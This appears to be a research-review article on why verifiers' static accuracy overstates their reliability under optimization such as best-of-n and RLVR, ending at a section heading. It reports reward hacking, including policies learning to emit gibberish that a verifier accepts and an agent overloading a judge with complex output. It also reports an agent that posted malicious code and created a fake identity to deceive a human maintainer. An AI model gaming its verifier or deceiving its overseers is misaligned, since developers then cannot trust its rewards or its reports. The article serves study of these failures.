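# Why a verifier's accuracy on ordinary samples overstates its accuracy under optimization

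## Verifiers, optimization and the claim in dispute

A verifier is a program, trained model or person that accepts, rejects or scores answers. Developers of language models use verifiers to measure how good a model's answers are and to get better ones. They get better answers either by generating many and keeping those the verifier scores highly, or by training the model to produce more high-scoring answers. The model that produces the answers is the generator, which researchers call the policy while it is in training.

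Most evidence about verifiers' reliability comes from tests on ordinary answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that almost all the error rates were measured on a fixed set of outputs, whereas a verifier in a training run faces outputs that keep changing. Researchers disagree about how well such rates predict a verifier's errors once outputs are selected, or a model is trained, to score well on it.

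In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) write a verifier as a function V(x, y) that takes a question x and an output y and returns a reward of 1 for accept or 0 for reject. They also define an ideal verifier V\*, which is always right and usually too expensive or impossible to build. An answer is correct if V\* would accept it and wrong otherwise. The developer decides what V\* should reward. As Gupta and Joshi point out, the right number reached through faulty reasoning is a correct answer if only the number matters, but not if the reasoning matters too.

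### Four kinds of verifier

The simplest kind of verifier is an answer-matching rule, which extracts the final answer from a response, standardizes the notation and compares the result with a reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that when popular rules accept an answer to a mathematics problem, it is correct more than 99% of the time, but that the rules reject about 14% of correct answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four common checkers on reference answers that had been rewritten without changing their mathematical meaning. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and adding a full stop at the end could be enough to cause a rejection. One of the four also accepts some wrong answers, because it tolerates a relative error of one part in ten thousand. For example, it accepts 10,001 when the right answer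 is 10,000.

The usual verifier for computer programs is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program that fails only on untested inputs will pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. One task required code that sends a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches that fail on a numeric password passed. Across the benchmark, stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041).

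Many tasks, such as writing a summary, have no reference answer and no code to run. For these, developers often use a reward model, which is a language model adapted to return a single number instead of text. They train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, and the number estimates how much people would like an answer.

The fourth kind is a language-model judge, an ordinary language model prompted to grade answers, often against a written rubric. (A person who grades answers is also a judge.) Developers sometimes combine kinds. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes how a model was trained to predict what a computer environment will show an agent next. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and for part of the data a program also checks the prediction directly. The developers weight the judge and the program 9 to 1, and they regard the program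 as a safeguard against the policy exploiting the judge.

### Counting a verifier's errors

Take an invented case in which a generator has answered 1,000 questions, 600 of them correctly, and a verifier has judged every answer.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

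The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 540 of 600, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 40 of 400, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, 540 of 580, or 93.1%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, 900 of 1,000, or 90%. For a verifier that returns a score, these rates depend on the threshold for acceptance, and an ROC curve plots TPR against FPR as that threshold changes.

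Precision depends on the generator as well as the verifier. Suppose the same verifier, with the same TPR and FPR, checks answers to a thousand harder questions, of which the generator gets only 100 right. The verifier accepts 90 correct answers and 90 wrong ones. Its accuracy is still 90%, but its precision has fallen to 50%.

Static accuracy is a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs that were neither selected nor optimized to pass it. To measure it, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, collected two answers to each question from ordinary language models, and had GPT-4o label the 8,000 answers as correct or wrong, so that they could compare any verifier's verdicts with the labels. On a sample of 1,000, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026)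 takes the same approach to language-model judges, using 2,458 instances in which a judge must decide whether a piece of work meets one criterion of a rubric. It ranks judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good cases accepted and the share of bad cases rejected, so that a judge cannot do well by accepting everything.

### Optimizing against a verifier

In best-of-n, the generator produces n answers to a question and the developer keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. The generator does not change. The relevant measure is how often the top-scored answer is correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that this can differ from the verifier's precision over all the answers it accepts.

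Rejection sampling means drawing answers until the verifier accepts one. Some researchers use the name for best-of-n as well, among them Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, but the procedures differ: best-of-n ranks a batch, while rejection sampling stops at the first answer to pass. If the verifier accepts a share s of the generator's answers to a question, a formula of Iyengar's gives the chance of ending up with a correct answer within N independent draws:

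precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

If the proportions in the table described the answers to one question, s would be 0.58. Five draws would then yield a correct accepted answer 91.9% of the time. More draws could never raise that above 93.1%, because they make it more likely that some answer passes, but not that a passing answer is correct.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator. The policy writes several answers to each question, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the better-scoring answers become more likely. When the score comes from a check such as an answer-matching rule or a set of unit tests, researchers speak of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and many now use the term for training on a judge's accept-or-reject verdicts too. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each answer's reward r with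 the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If one of the accepted answers is wrong, training still makes it more likely, just as it does the right one. The next batch is sampled from the updated policy, so small increases can compound over hundreds of rounds until a rare kind of answer becomes the usual one. Best-of-n with a hundred draws, by contrast, will rarely find an answer that the generator produces once in a million tries.

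Researchers commonly measure how far optimization has moved a generator by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its new output distribution π and its original one π₀:

KL = average over outputs y from π of ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The KL divergence is measured in nats and is zero if nothing has changed. Rejection sampling with a verifier that always accepts the same half of the generator's answers gives ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Best-of-n gives ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The measure is less useful for comparing methods, because in experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for a similar improvement.

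To find out whether optimization has helped, an experimenter needs two scores. The proxy reward is the score being optimized. The gold reward is a trusted score or label that the experimenter uses only to check the result. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, in place of human judgement, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences as proxies. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

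This is the pattern of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the effect as occurring when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four ways this can happen.

### The claim, and two weaker ones

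For verifiers, the claim in dispute is that a low error rate on ordinary outputs does not imply a low error rate on outputs selected for high scores from the same verifier, or produced by a model trained to get them. Gupta and Joshi make a similar but stronger claim when they conclude that accuracy measured before training "says little about robustness during it". The claim in dispute is only that the first error rate does not guarantee the second, and the two may still be close for many verifiers.

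A single counterexample establishes the claim in that strict form, and Huang and colleagues supply one. They fine-tuned a small language model verifier to judge mathematical answers. On a hard set of answers, all of which a rule-based checker had failed to accept, its average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its average TPR from 0.49 to 0.62. They then used it, behind the rule-based checker, as the reward for training a policy. After about 450 training steps the reward rose sharply, while the gold reward, which GPT-4o supplied, then fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier accepted these answers. The verifier without fine-tuning was less accurate on the static test, but its own training run showed no such divergence between the two rewards. A different verifier, which gives its verdict without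 first writing out any reasoning, scored well on the static test and also showed no divergence. The experiment therefore refutes the implication, but it does not show that high static accuracy is a bad sign.

Evidence that verifiers make mistakes supports a weaker proposition than the claim, though the two are easy to confuse. Xin found mistakes in answer checkers, and Yu and colleagues found them in unit tests, but a verifier can make mistakes at the same rate however the generator changes. If a verifier reverses its verdict at random one time in ten, its FPR is 10% on ordinary outputs and stays 10% after any amount of training the generator, because nothing in an answer makes the error more likely.

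The other is that scores rise under training. A policy that is learning to solve the problems will earn more reward, so a rise is expected. Even an inflated score does not show that optimization made the verifier's errors more frequent. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained a small coding model on the same tasks under two rewards, one from a benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and one from roughly a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests accepted wrong programs and inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On held-out tasks, however, the two versions of the model finished 0.20 points apart, and the share of false positives was already at its long-run level in the first training steps and did not grow. Zhang's models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters and the main runs lasted 400 steps, so larger models or longer training could behave differently.

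### Three views of how much it matters

Few researchers would defend the implication that the claim denies. They part over what a developer with a good static test result should expect.

One view is that a verifier's measured accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy under optimization, because optimization favours exactly those outputs that the verifier gets wrong. This view descends from Goodhart's law, and its holders have in mind cases like the collapse that Huang and colleagues observed.

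A second view is that "an imperfect verifier is good enough", a phrase from the title of a paper by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They reversed up to 20% of the rewards at random in a coding experiment, and performance ended, on average, within one percentage point of that from training with clean rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for a similar conclusion: as long as a verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, noise in its verdicts mainly slows learning.

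Egashira and colleagues hold the third view, that the harm depends on the kind of error. They argue that random errors mostly slow training, while a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger may stall or ruin it, even if it was rare at the start.

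## Accuracy depends on which outputs are judged

In all three views, a verifier's accuracy is an average over a set of answers, so it can change when the set changes, even if the verifier would still judge each answer the same way.

### Accuracy as an average

Let p be the share of a generator's answers that are correct. The verifier is right about a correct answer when it accepts it and right about a wrong answer when it rejects it, so

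accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

The value of p depends on the generator and the questions. It drops out of the formula only if TPR and 1 − FPR are equal, which is why the verifier in the earlier example was 90% accurate on both sets of questions. For most verifiers, the two rates differ. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found that a judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. At those rates, its accuracy would be 89% for a generator that is right nine times in ten and 58% for one that is right two times in ten. An answer-matching rule that accepts 86% of correct answers and no wrong ones would be slightly less accurate than the judge for the first generator, at 87%, but far more accurate for the second, at 97%.

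TPR and FPR are also averages, and *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) defines both over the generator's output distribution. If the generator starts to make different mistakes, the FPR can change even though the verifier still accepts the same set of answers. Suppose a verifier accepts 2% of answers that contain an arithmetic slip and 82% of answers that argue well for a false conclusion. If 90% of wrong answers are slips and the rest are well argued, the FPR is 10%. It rises to 42% if the two kinds are equally common.

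*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect made-up references in academic writing, gives an example. Two language models caught 87–94% of the fakes made by altering existing references, but only 72% and 73% of the 90 fakes written by a third model, GPT-5.1. If a missed fake counts as a false positive, the false positive rate was 6–13% on the altered references and 27–28% on the written ones. GPT-5.1 caught only 66% of its own fakes, so familiarity with the source did not help. A single detection rate for any of these models would depend on the proportion of each kind of fake in the test.

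*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the false positive rate as a property of each instance, with a distribution over the generator's own wrong outputs. A test of the verifier must therefore use wrong outputs from that generator, because a verifier can do very well on synthetic errors, or on another model's, and still miss that generator's errors.

### Accuracy on selected outputs

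Selection changes the collection of answers in a particular way. When a developer draws answers until one passes, the answer that comes out has passed by construction. Correct answers that the verifier rejected along the way cost extra draws, but they do not make the final answer any less likely to be correct. The verdict on every surviving answer is "accept", and that verdict is right exactly when the answer is correct. Accuracy on accepted answers is therefore the same thing as precision:

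precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The table compares the verifier from the earlier example (A) with a second verifier (B) that has the same 90% TPR but an FPR of 1% instead of 10%.

| Share of answers that are correct (p) | A: accuracy | A: precision | B: accuracy | B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 98.8% | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 90% | 79.4% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 32.1% | 98.6% | 82.6% |
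| 1% | 90% | 8.3% | 98.9% | 47.6% |

Verifier A is 90% accurate in every row, but at p = 5% two out of three answers it accepts are wrong. Verifier B's accuracy rises as its precision falls. When nearly all answers are wrong, accuracy mostly measures how often the verifier rejects wrong answers, which B does well. But the few wrong answers B accepts eventually outnumber the correct ones it accepts.

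The table would be the same if verifier A made its errors at random and the generator did nothing to exploit them. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 9 for verifier A. At p = 5%, this raises the odds from 1:19 to 9:19. To reach 90% precision at the same p, a verifier with a TPR of 90% would need an FPR of about 0.5%.

Precision varies from question to question because p does. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, as the ground truth. In a simple model they fitted to one generator, Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. In this model, the generator writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time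 on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones on both kinds of task. An accepted program is therefore correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one.

When a model retries each task until the verifier accepts a program, most easy tasks get an accepted program within the first few attempts. The remaining tasks are mostly hard, so later acceptances are more often wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of returned programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts allowed, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and gradually for the Code Llama models, a difference they could not explain. When they assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models they tried, even if computation was free.

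A static test can mislead about ranking as well as acceptance, because it pools answers to many questions, while best-of-n ranks answers to a single question. A common measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. For a language model that scored software patches on SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found an area of 0.79 when patches for all tasks were pooled, but 0.75 within tasks. The model tended to give higher scores to every patch for an easy task. This raises the pooled area, because patches for easy tasks are more often correct, but it doesn't help the model choose between two patches for the same task.

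### The worst case

Under best-of-n, where only the top-scored answer counts, a verifier can do worse than its precision. Suppose that a share e of a generator's ordinary outputs are wrong answers that the verifier scores above everything else. Best-of-n returns one of them whenever at least one turns up among the n draws. The chance that every draw misses is (1 − e)^n, so

chance of returning a top-scoring error = 1 − (1 − e)^n

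If e is 1%, the chance is 10% for n = 10, 63% for n = 100 and more than 99.99% for n = 1,000. A static test counts these errors at their ordinary frequency, so it could measure the verifier's accuracy as 99%.

The same 99% could also describe a verifier that is safe to optimize against. If its errors all score below every correct answer, best-of-n will return an error only when it has drawn no correct answers. Static accuracy therefore limits the damage but doesn't determine how much will occur. This limit is useful for small n, because the formula never exceeds n × e. Iyengar proves a similar bound for verifiers that only accept or reject. Compared with an otherwise identical verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, the loss is at most n times the share of outputs that are both wrong and accepted. These verifiers also avoid the worst case at large n, because the wrong answers they accept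 tie with the correct ones. If the developer picks among the accepted answers at random, the chance of picking a wrong one approaches 1 minus the verifier's precision on that question as n grows.

Testing on more ordinary outputs narrows the limit slowly. If a verifier has an e of 0.3% on every question, a test on 1,000 ordinary outputs has a 5% chance of missing all the verifier's top-scoring errors, and best-of-1,000 has a 95% chance of returning one. The two figures add up to 100% because best-of-n is itself a search through n ordinary outputs. A test on fewer outputs than the optimizer searches can easily miss the errors the optimizer finds.

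Reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes the probabilities themselves. Suppose that training moves all of a policy's output into a region that originally had probability e. The smallest change that achieves this keeps the relative frequencies inside the region and multiplies each of them by 1/e, which is also what happens when a sampler discards everything outside the region. The ratio π(y)/π₀(y) is then 1/e for every output, and the KL divergence is its logarithm:

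KL = ln(1/e)

For a region of probability one in a million, this divergence is 13.8 nats. Best-of-n would need about 2.7 million draws to reach it, but for a trained policy it can be a small change. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token. In an answer of 500 tokens, 13.8 nats averages less than 0.03 nats per token.

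Shifting only half of the output into the one-in-a-million region takes a KL divergence of at least 6.2 nats, and shifting a tenth takes about 1.06, which is less than the 1.4 nats of best-of-10. If the region consists of errors that the verifier accepts, a verifier that was right about 99.9999% of ordinary outputs could lose ten percentage points of accuracy after training moves the distribution by about one nat, and could be wrong about every output after 13.8. A cap on KL divergence gives a weak guarantee by itself because it limits how far the distribution moves but not in which direction. The formula cannot show whether training ever finds such a region, which is an empirical question.

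### The same verifier with different generators

A verifier's error rates also differ between generators that nobody has optimized against it. The most thorough measurements are in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used each of 15 language models as both a generator and a judge on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The judges saw no reference answer. They wrote out their reasoning and then labeled the generator's answer correct or incorrect.

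A strong generator fails mostly on hard problems, so comparing generators on all their wrong answers would mix up the effect of the generator with the effect of the problem. Zhou and colleagues therefore used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once in 64 attempts, and took one wrong answer per problem from each generator. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge in mathematics, the FPR, which is the share of wrong answers accepted, was 32% for answers by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for answers by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The FPR rose with stronger generators in all three subjects and for nearly all the judges, and the rise persisted with judges that reason at length before they decide. The TPR was already high and rose slightly with stronger generators.

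Their explanation is that weak models make obvious mistakes, while strong models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. To test this, they had another language model check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. These flaws were rarer in answers from stronger generators.

Faulty labels may account for part of the decline. If the reference answer to a problem is wrong, a strong generator's correct answer will be marked wrong, and a judge that accepts it will appear to have made a mistake. Restricting the comparison to problems on which every generator "failed" makes such cases more common. Zhou and colleagues rechecked apparent failures with other matching programs and two language models, but these checks used the same references, so they could catch differences in notation but not errors in the references.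 Label errors seem unlikely to produce the whole drop from 0.68 to 0.17, and they would not explain why surface flaws become rarer.

The decline limits how much a verifier can improve a strong generator's results. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 percentage points below the larger Gemma2-27B before filtering. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the answers that GPT-4o, acting as the judge, accepted, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. Filtering helped most for generators of weak to middling ability, whose mistakes the judge could still recognize, and helped little for the strongest.

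Question difficulty mainly affects the other error rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, who summarize the same experiments, the judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so on a hard problem they could reject a correct answer because their own was wrong. On hard questions, p and TPR both fall, which lowers precision.

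Huang and colleagues found that one popular rule-based checker accepted 92% of the correct answers from two models trained to reason at length, and a clearly larger share of those from weaker models. They attribute the gap to complex questions that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers the rules fail to match. Three rule-based checkers accepted 92% to 95% of correct answers on a standard mathematics dataset, 78% to 88% on a harder one, and 35% to 58% on general science questions, where answers take more varied forms.

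TPR fell with stronger generators in Huang and colleagues' study but rose in Zhou and colleagues' study. The studies used different verifiers and also compared generators differently. Zhou and colleagues compared generators on a common set of problems. Huang and colleagues did not control for which problems each generator solved, and a stronger generator's correct answers include more that are hard to verify. Their comparison is closer to what happens in practice, because a developer who switches to a stronger model gets both new answers and a new mix of solved questions.

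The near-perfect precision of these rules also depends on the generators that produced the test answers. If a generator is right nine times in ten and the checker's TPR is 94%, a precision of 99% allows an FPR as high as 8.5%, because there are so few wrong answers to accept. With a generator that is right one time in ten, the same checker would have a precision of 55%. Huang and colleagues' checkers exceeded 99% precision on most datasets, and their FPR may well be far lower than 8.5%, but we can't tell from precision without also knowing the share of correct answers.

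### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Published trends for unit tests seem contradictory because the studies measure different error rates. Iyengar calculated the share of wrong programs that HumanEval's original tests accept, which is the FPR as defined here. It rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Its rank correlation with model ability was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, or 1 minus precision, and concluded that weaker models produce false positives at a higher rate.

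Both trends can hold at once. Suppose Vicuna-7B writes a correct program 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. Then 12% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's wrong programs are about twenty times as likely to pass, but it writes so few of them that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

Precision indicates whether to trust a program that has passed the tests. Stroebl and colleagues used it to show that if a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than a weak model's passing programs, no number of retries will let the weak model catch up. Judging whether the tests can still tell a given generator's good programs from its bad ones also requires the FPR, which rises as the generator gets better.

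Iyengar presents the rising FPR as a replication of the earlier study. For HumanEval and MBPP, Iyengar reanalyzed programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, so those results are not independent evidence. Independent evidence comes only from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, where Iyengar ran 80,403 programs and found the same ordering, though among only three generators.

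Better models get more of their wrong programs past the tests, perhaps because those programs are more often nearly right. For example, one HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and colleagues found a program that also rounded each number down to an integer, and it passed because the original tests used only integers. Weak models often write programs that fail on almost any input, which even a few tests will catch.

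If a verifier returns a score, adjusting its acceptance threshold for each generator can partly correct the problem. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers to MATH-500 problems from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers would pass. The difference disappeared, with only 9 of the 19 still accepting the larger model's wrong answers more often. The reward models had been giving higher scores to the larger model's answers, whether right or wrong. But resetting the threshold requires labelled answers from the new generator, and unit tests that a program either passes or fails have no threshold to reset.

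Iyengar advises measuring a verifier again whenever the generator changes. Reinforcement learning changes the generator at every step and, if it works, makes it stronger. A rise in the FPR during training therefore does not by itself show that the policy has learned to exploit the verifier, because a policy that was only getting better at the task could produce the same rise by making subtler mistakes. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter could run the same verifier on wrong answers from an equally capable model that had never been trained against it.

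## The case that measured accuracy says little once optimization begins

People who put little trust in static accuracy think that an optimizer's tendency to find false positives matters more than how large or careful the test was. They start by noting that most scores are proxies for something else. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. Because such proxies are incomplete, models learn to reward hack, which means pursuing a strategy that scores highly but that the developer did not intend.

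*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, argues that the importance of an error depends on how the developer uses the score. If a developer uses a verifier to filter a fixed collection of recordings, occasional errors average out. But if the score becomes a training reward, training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highly, and one rare region of wrong scores can make the verifier useless. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that repeated reward feedback is enough for the policy to find such a region, even without access to the verifier's code.

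Statistical guarantees have the same problem. A developer can measure a verifier's errors on a held-out set and use them to set an error margin that should cover the true outcome, say, 90% of the time. That coverage holds only if later outputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Wan and colleagues note that filtering outputs by the verifier's scores is enough to break this condition.

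### How optimization breaks a proxy

The usual theoretical basis for this view is a taxonomy that Scott Garrabrant proposed and then developed in a paper with David Manheim. Garrabrant's example, in MIRI's *New paper*, uses height as a proxy for basketball ability. Height helps, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, who is 6 feet 3 inches tall.

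That gap, the regressional effect, comes from noise. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus a random error, so an answer with a high score is probably good, but the error has probably raised its score too. In an invented example, a judge marks essays out of ten. Half the essays deserve a 6 and half a 7, and the judge's mark is equally likely to be a point too high, exactly right or a point too low. The marks are right on average, but every essay marked 8 deserves a 7, so a developer who samples many essays and keeps the one with the top mark will usually overestimate its quality by a point.

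The extremal effect occurs when optimization pushes outputs outside the range where people checked the proxy, and the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did within that range. For example, height can predict basketball ability among most people, but the tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges, which may read too low when the wind exceeds the speed they were built for.

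*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, describes training an agent with the benchmark's own verifier, which included a language-model judge, as the reward. On search tasks, the agent learned to put increasingly complex material into its output until the judge could no longer evaluate it properly and accepted wrong results. Ordinary outputs do not contain such material, so testing the verifier on them would have been unlikely to reveal the weakness. The developers added a check on the style of the output, and the exploit stopped.

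The adversarial effect requires an agent whose goal differs from that of the person who chose the proxy. For example, aspiring basketball players might lie about their height. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a more serious case, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in a lecture. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second identity and posed as a user of the product to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. The maintainer was acting as a verifier, and a good record of judging honest requests would have been weak evidence of the maintainer's ability to judge this one.

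Something similar can happen even if the policy in training has no goal of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases in which the person who chose the proxy creates the conflict by rewarding it. They call these cobra effects, after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Training on a verifier's verdicts similarly rewards whatever the verifier accepts, so it can spread a behaviour even if the policy doesn't represent the verifier. Some models do seem to represent it. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research discusses transcripts in which models reason about their graders.

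The remaining effect, the causal one, occurs when someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal, like a teacher who wants students to learn but only changes their grades.

### Whether regressional error is Goodhart's law

Some critics of the taxonomy object that the regressional effect is just the ordinary error of choosing by an imperfect measure. In the essay example, the judge's high marks are no noisier than its other marks. Essays marked 5 deserve a 6, those marked 6 or 7 deserve 6.5 on average, and those marked 8 deserve a 7, so essays with higher marks are never worse on average. Keeping the top-marked essay is still the developer's best choice. The measure is still a good one after becoming a target, and it is hard to find the "collapse" of a statistical relationship that Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires.

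Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four, because with any inexact proxy it "cannot be avoided". A defender could add that a developer cares about the outputs that survive selection. The judge's marks are unbiased over all essays but a full point too high for those it marks 8. Anyone who takes the winning mark at face value will therefore overrate the essay, and an average over ordinary essays would not reveal the error.

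That reply justifies keeping the regressional effect in the taxonomy, but it does little to support the view that measured accuracy is a poor guide once optimization begins. A developer who has measured the judge's noise can calculate the overestimate in advance, although the result depends on the shape of the noise, and noise with rare, very large errors does far more damage than bell-shaped noise. So in the purely regressional case, a good static test provides most of what the developer needs. The case for the view depends mainly on the extremal and adversarial effects, because the static test contains few or no examples of the outputs that matter there.

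### Where the remaining reward lies

A second argument does not depend on the taxonomy. Suppose a policy solves 60% of its training problems every time and will never solve the rest. The verifier accepts every correct answer and one wrong answer in 400. It is therefore 99.9% accurate on this policy's outputs, and the average reward is 0.601. The highest possible reward is 1, so the policy can still gain up to 0.399, but only by giving wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

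Making the errors ten times rarer would barely change this sum, raising it to 0.3999. If the policy learned to give a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on every problem it cannot solve, the reward would reach 1 and the verifier's accuracy would drop to 60%. The verifier would be unchanged, and the policy would solve the same number of problems.

Group Relative Policy Optimization compares each answer with the others to the same question, so the policy learns nothing when all the answers get the same reward. If a policy always solves some problems and never solves the others, a perfect verifier would give every answer to a given problem the same reward, and the training signal comes entirely from the verifier's errors. For example, if the verifier wrongly accepts one of eight answers to an unsolved problem, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that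 size, and the other seven get −0.38 each.

Real policies can usually still learn to solve more problems, so they can increase their reward through correct answers as well as false positives. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, a policy can also gain reward legitimately by learning to write its correct answers in a form that passes. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which models learned to add the formatting that their answer checker looked for.

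Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when reward rises while correctness falls. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, and they treat training as a smooth climb towards higher reward, without the randomness of sampling. Let s be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and h the share of those that are wrong, so that h is 1 minus precision. The average reward is s, and the share of outputs that are correct is s(1 − h). With reward rising, correctness falls whenever

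s × (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of increase of s)

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. For example, if s rises from 60% to 70% while h rises from 5% to 25%, a developer who watches only the reward sees a ten-point improvement, but the share of correct answers falls from 57% to 52.5%.

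Moya and colleagues attribute the growth of h to two pressures. First, accepted errors reinforce themselves in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. Second, whatever makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also favour accepted errors over correct answers, an effect they call leakage. Leakage can be negative, in which case learning the task helps eliminate the errors. When errors are very rare, self-reinforcement is close to zero, so their share grows only if leakage is positive, which means a rare error is not always as dangerous as a common one.

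If the share of correct answers has already reached its maximum, though, the same equations imply that accepted errors always spread. Their percentage growth is proportional to how common they already are, so, other things being equal, an error that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to become common. Under these assumptions rarity only delays the damage, but a real training run samples a limited number of answers, so a rare enough error may never become common before the run ends.

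Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer cannot detect the problem from the training record alone. The record would contain the same prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients whether the accepted answers were all correct or partly wrong, because only the verdicts affect training. The proof assumes that the developer has no other information about correctness. A developer who reads a sample of the accepted answers and notices that they are nonsense has such information, and Moya and colleagues propose this kind of audit as the remedy.

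### Equal error rates with different results

If static accuracy predicts little about the result of optimization, verifiers with the same error rate could produce very different policies. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested this on 64 prompts. The verifier accepted exactly one wrong answer per prompt, which kept the static false positive rate constant, but the number of prompts on which it accepted the same wrong answer varied. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to policies whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points.

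The policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on one affects its answers to the others. A count of errors leaves out this connection. Because the experiment is small and its errors are planted, it shows only that the static error rate can miss something important. It doesn't show how often this happens with the verifiers developers use.

### The training runs of Huang and colleagues

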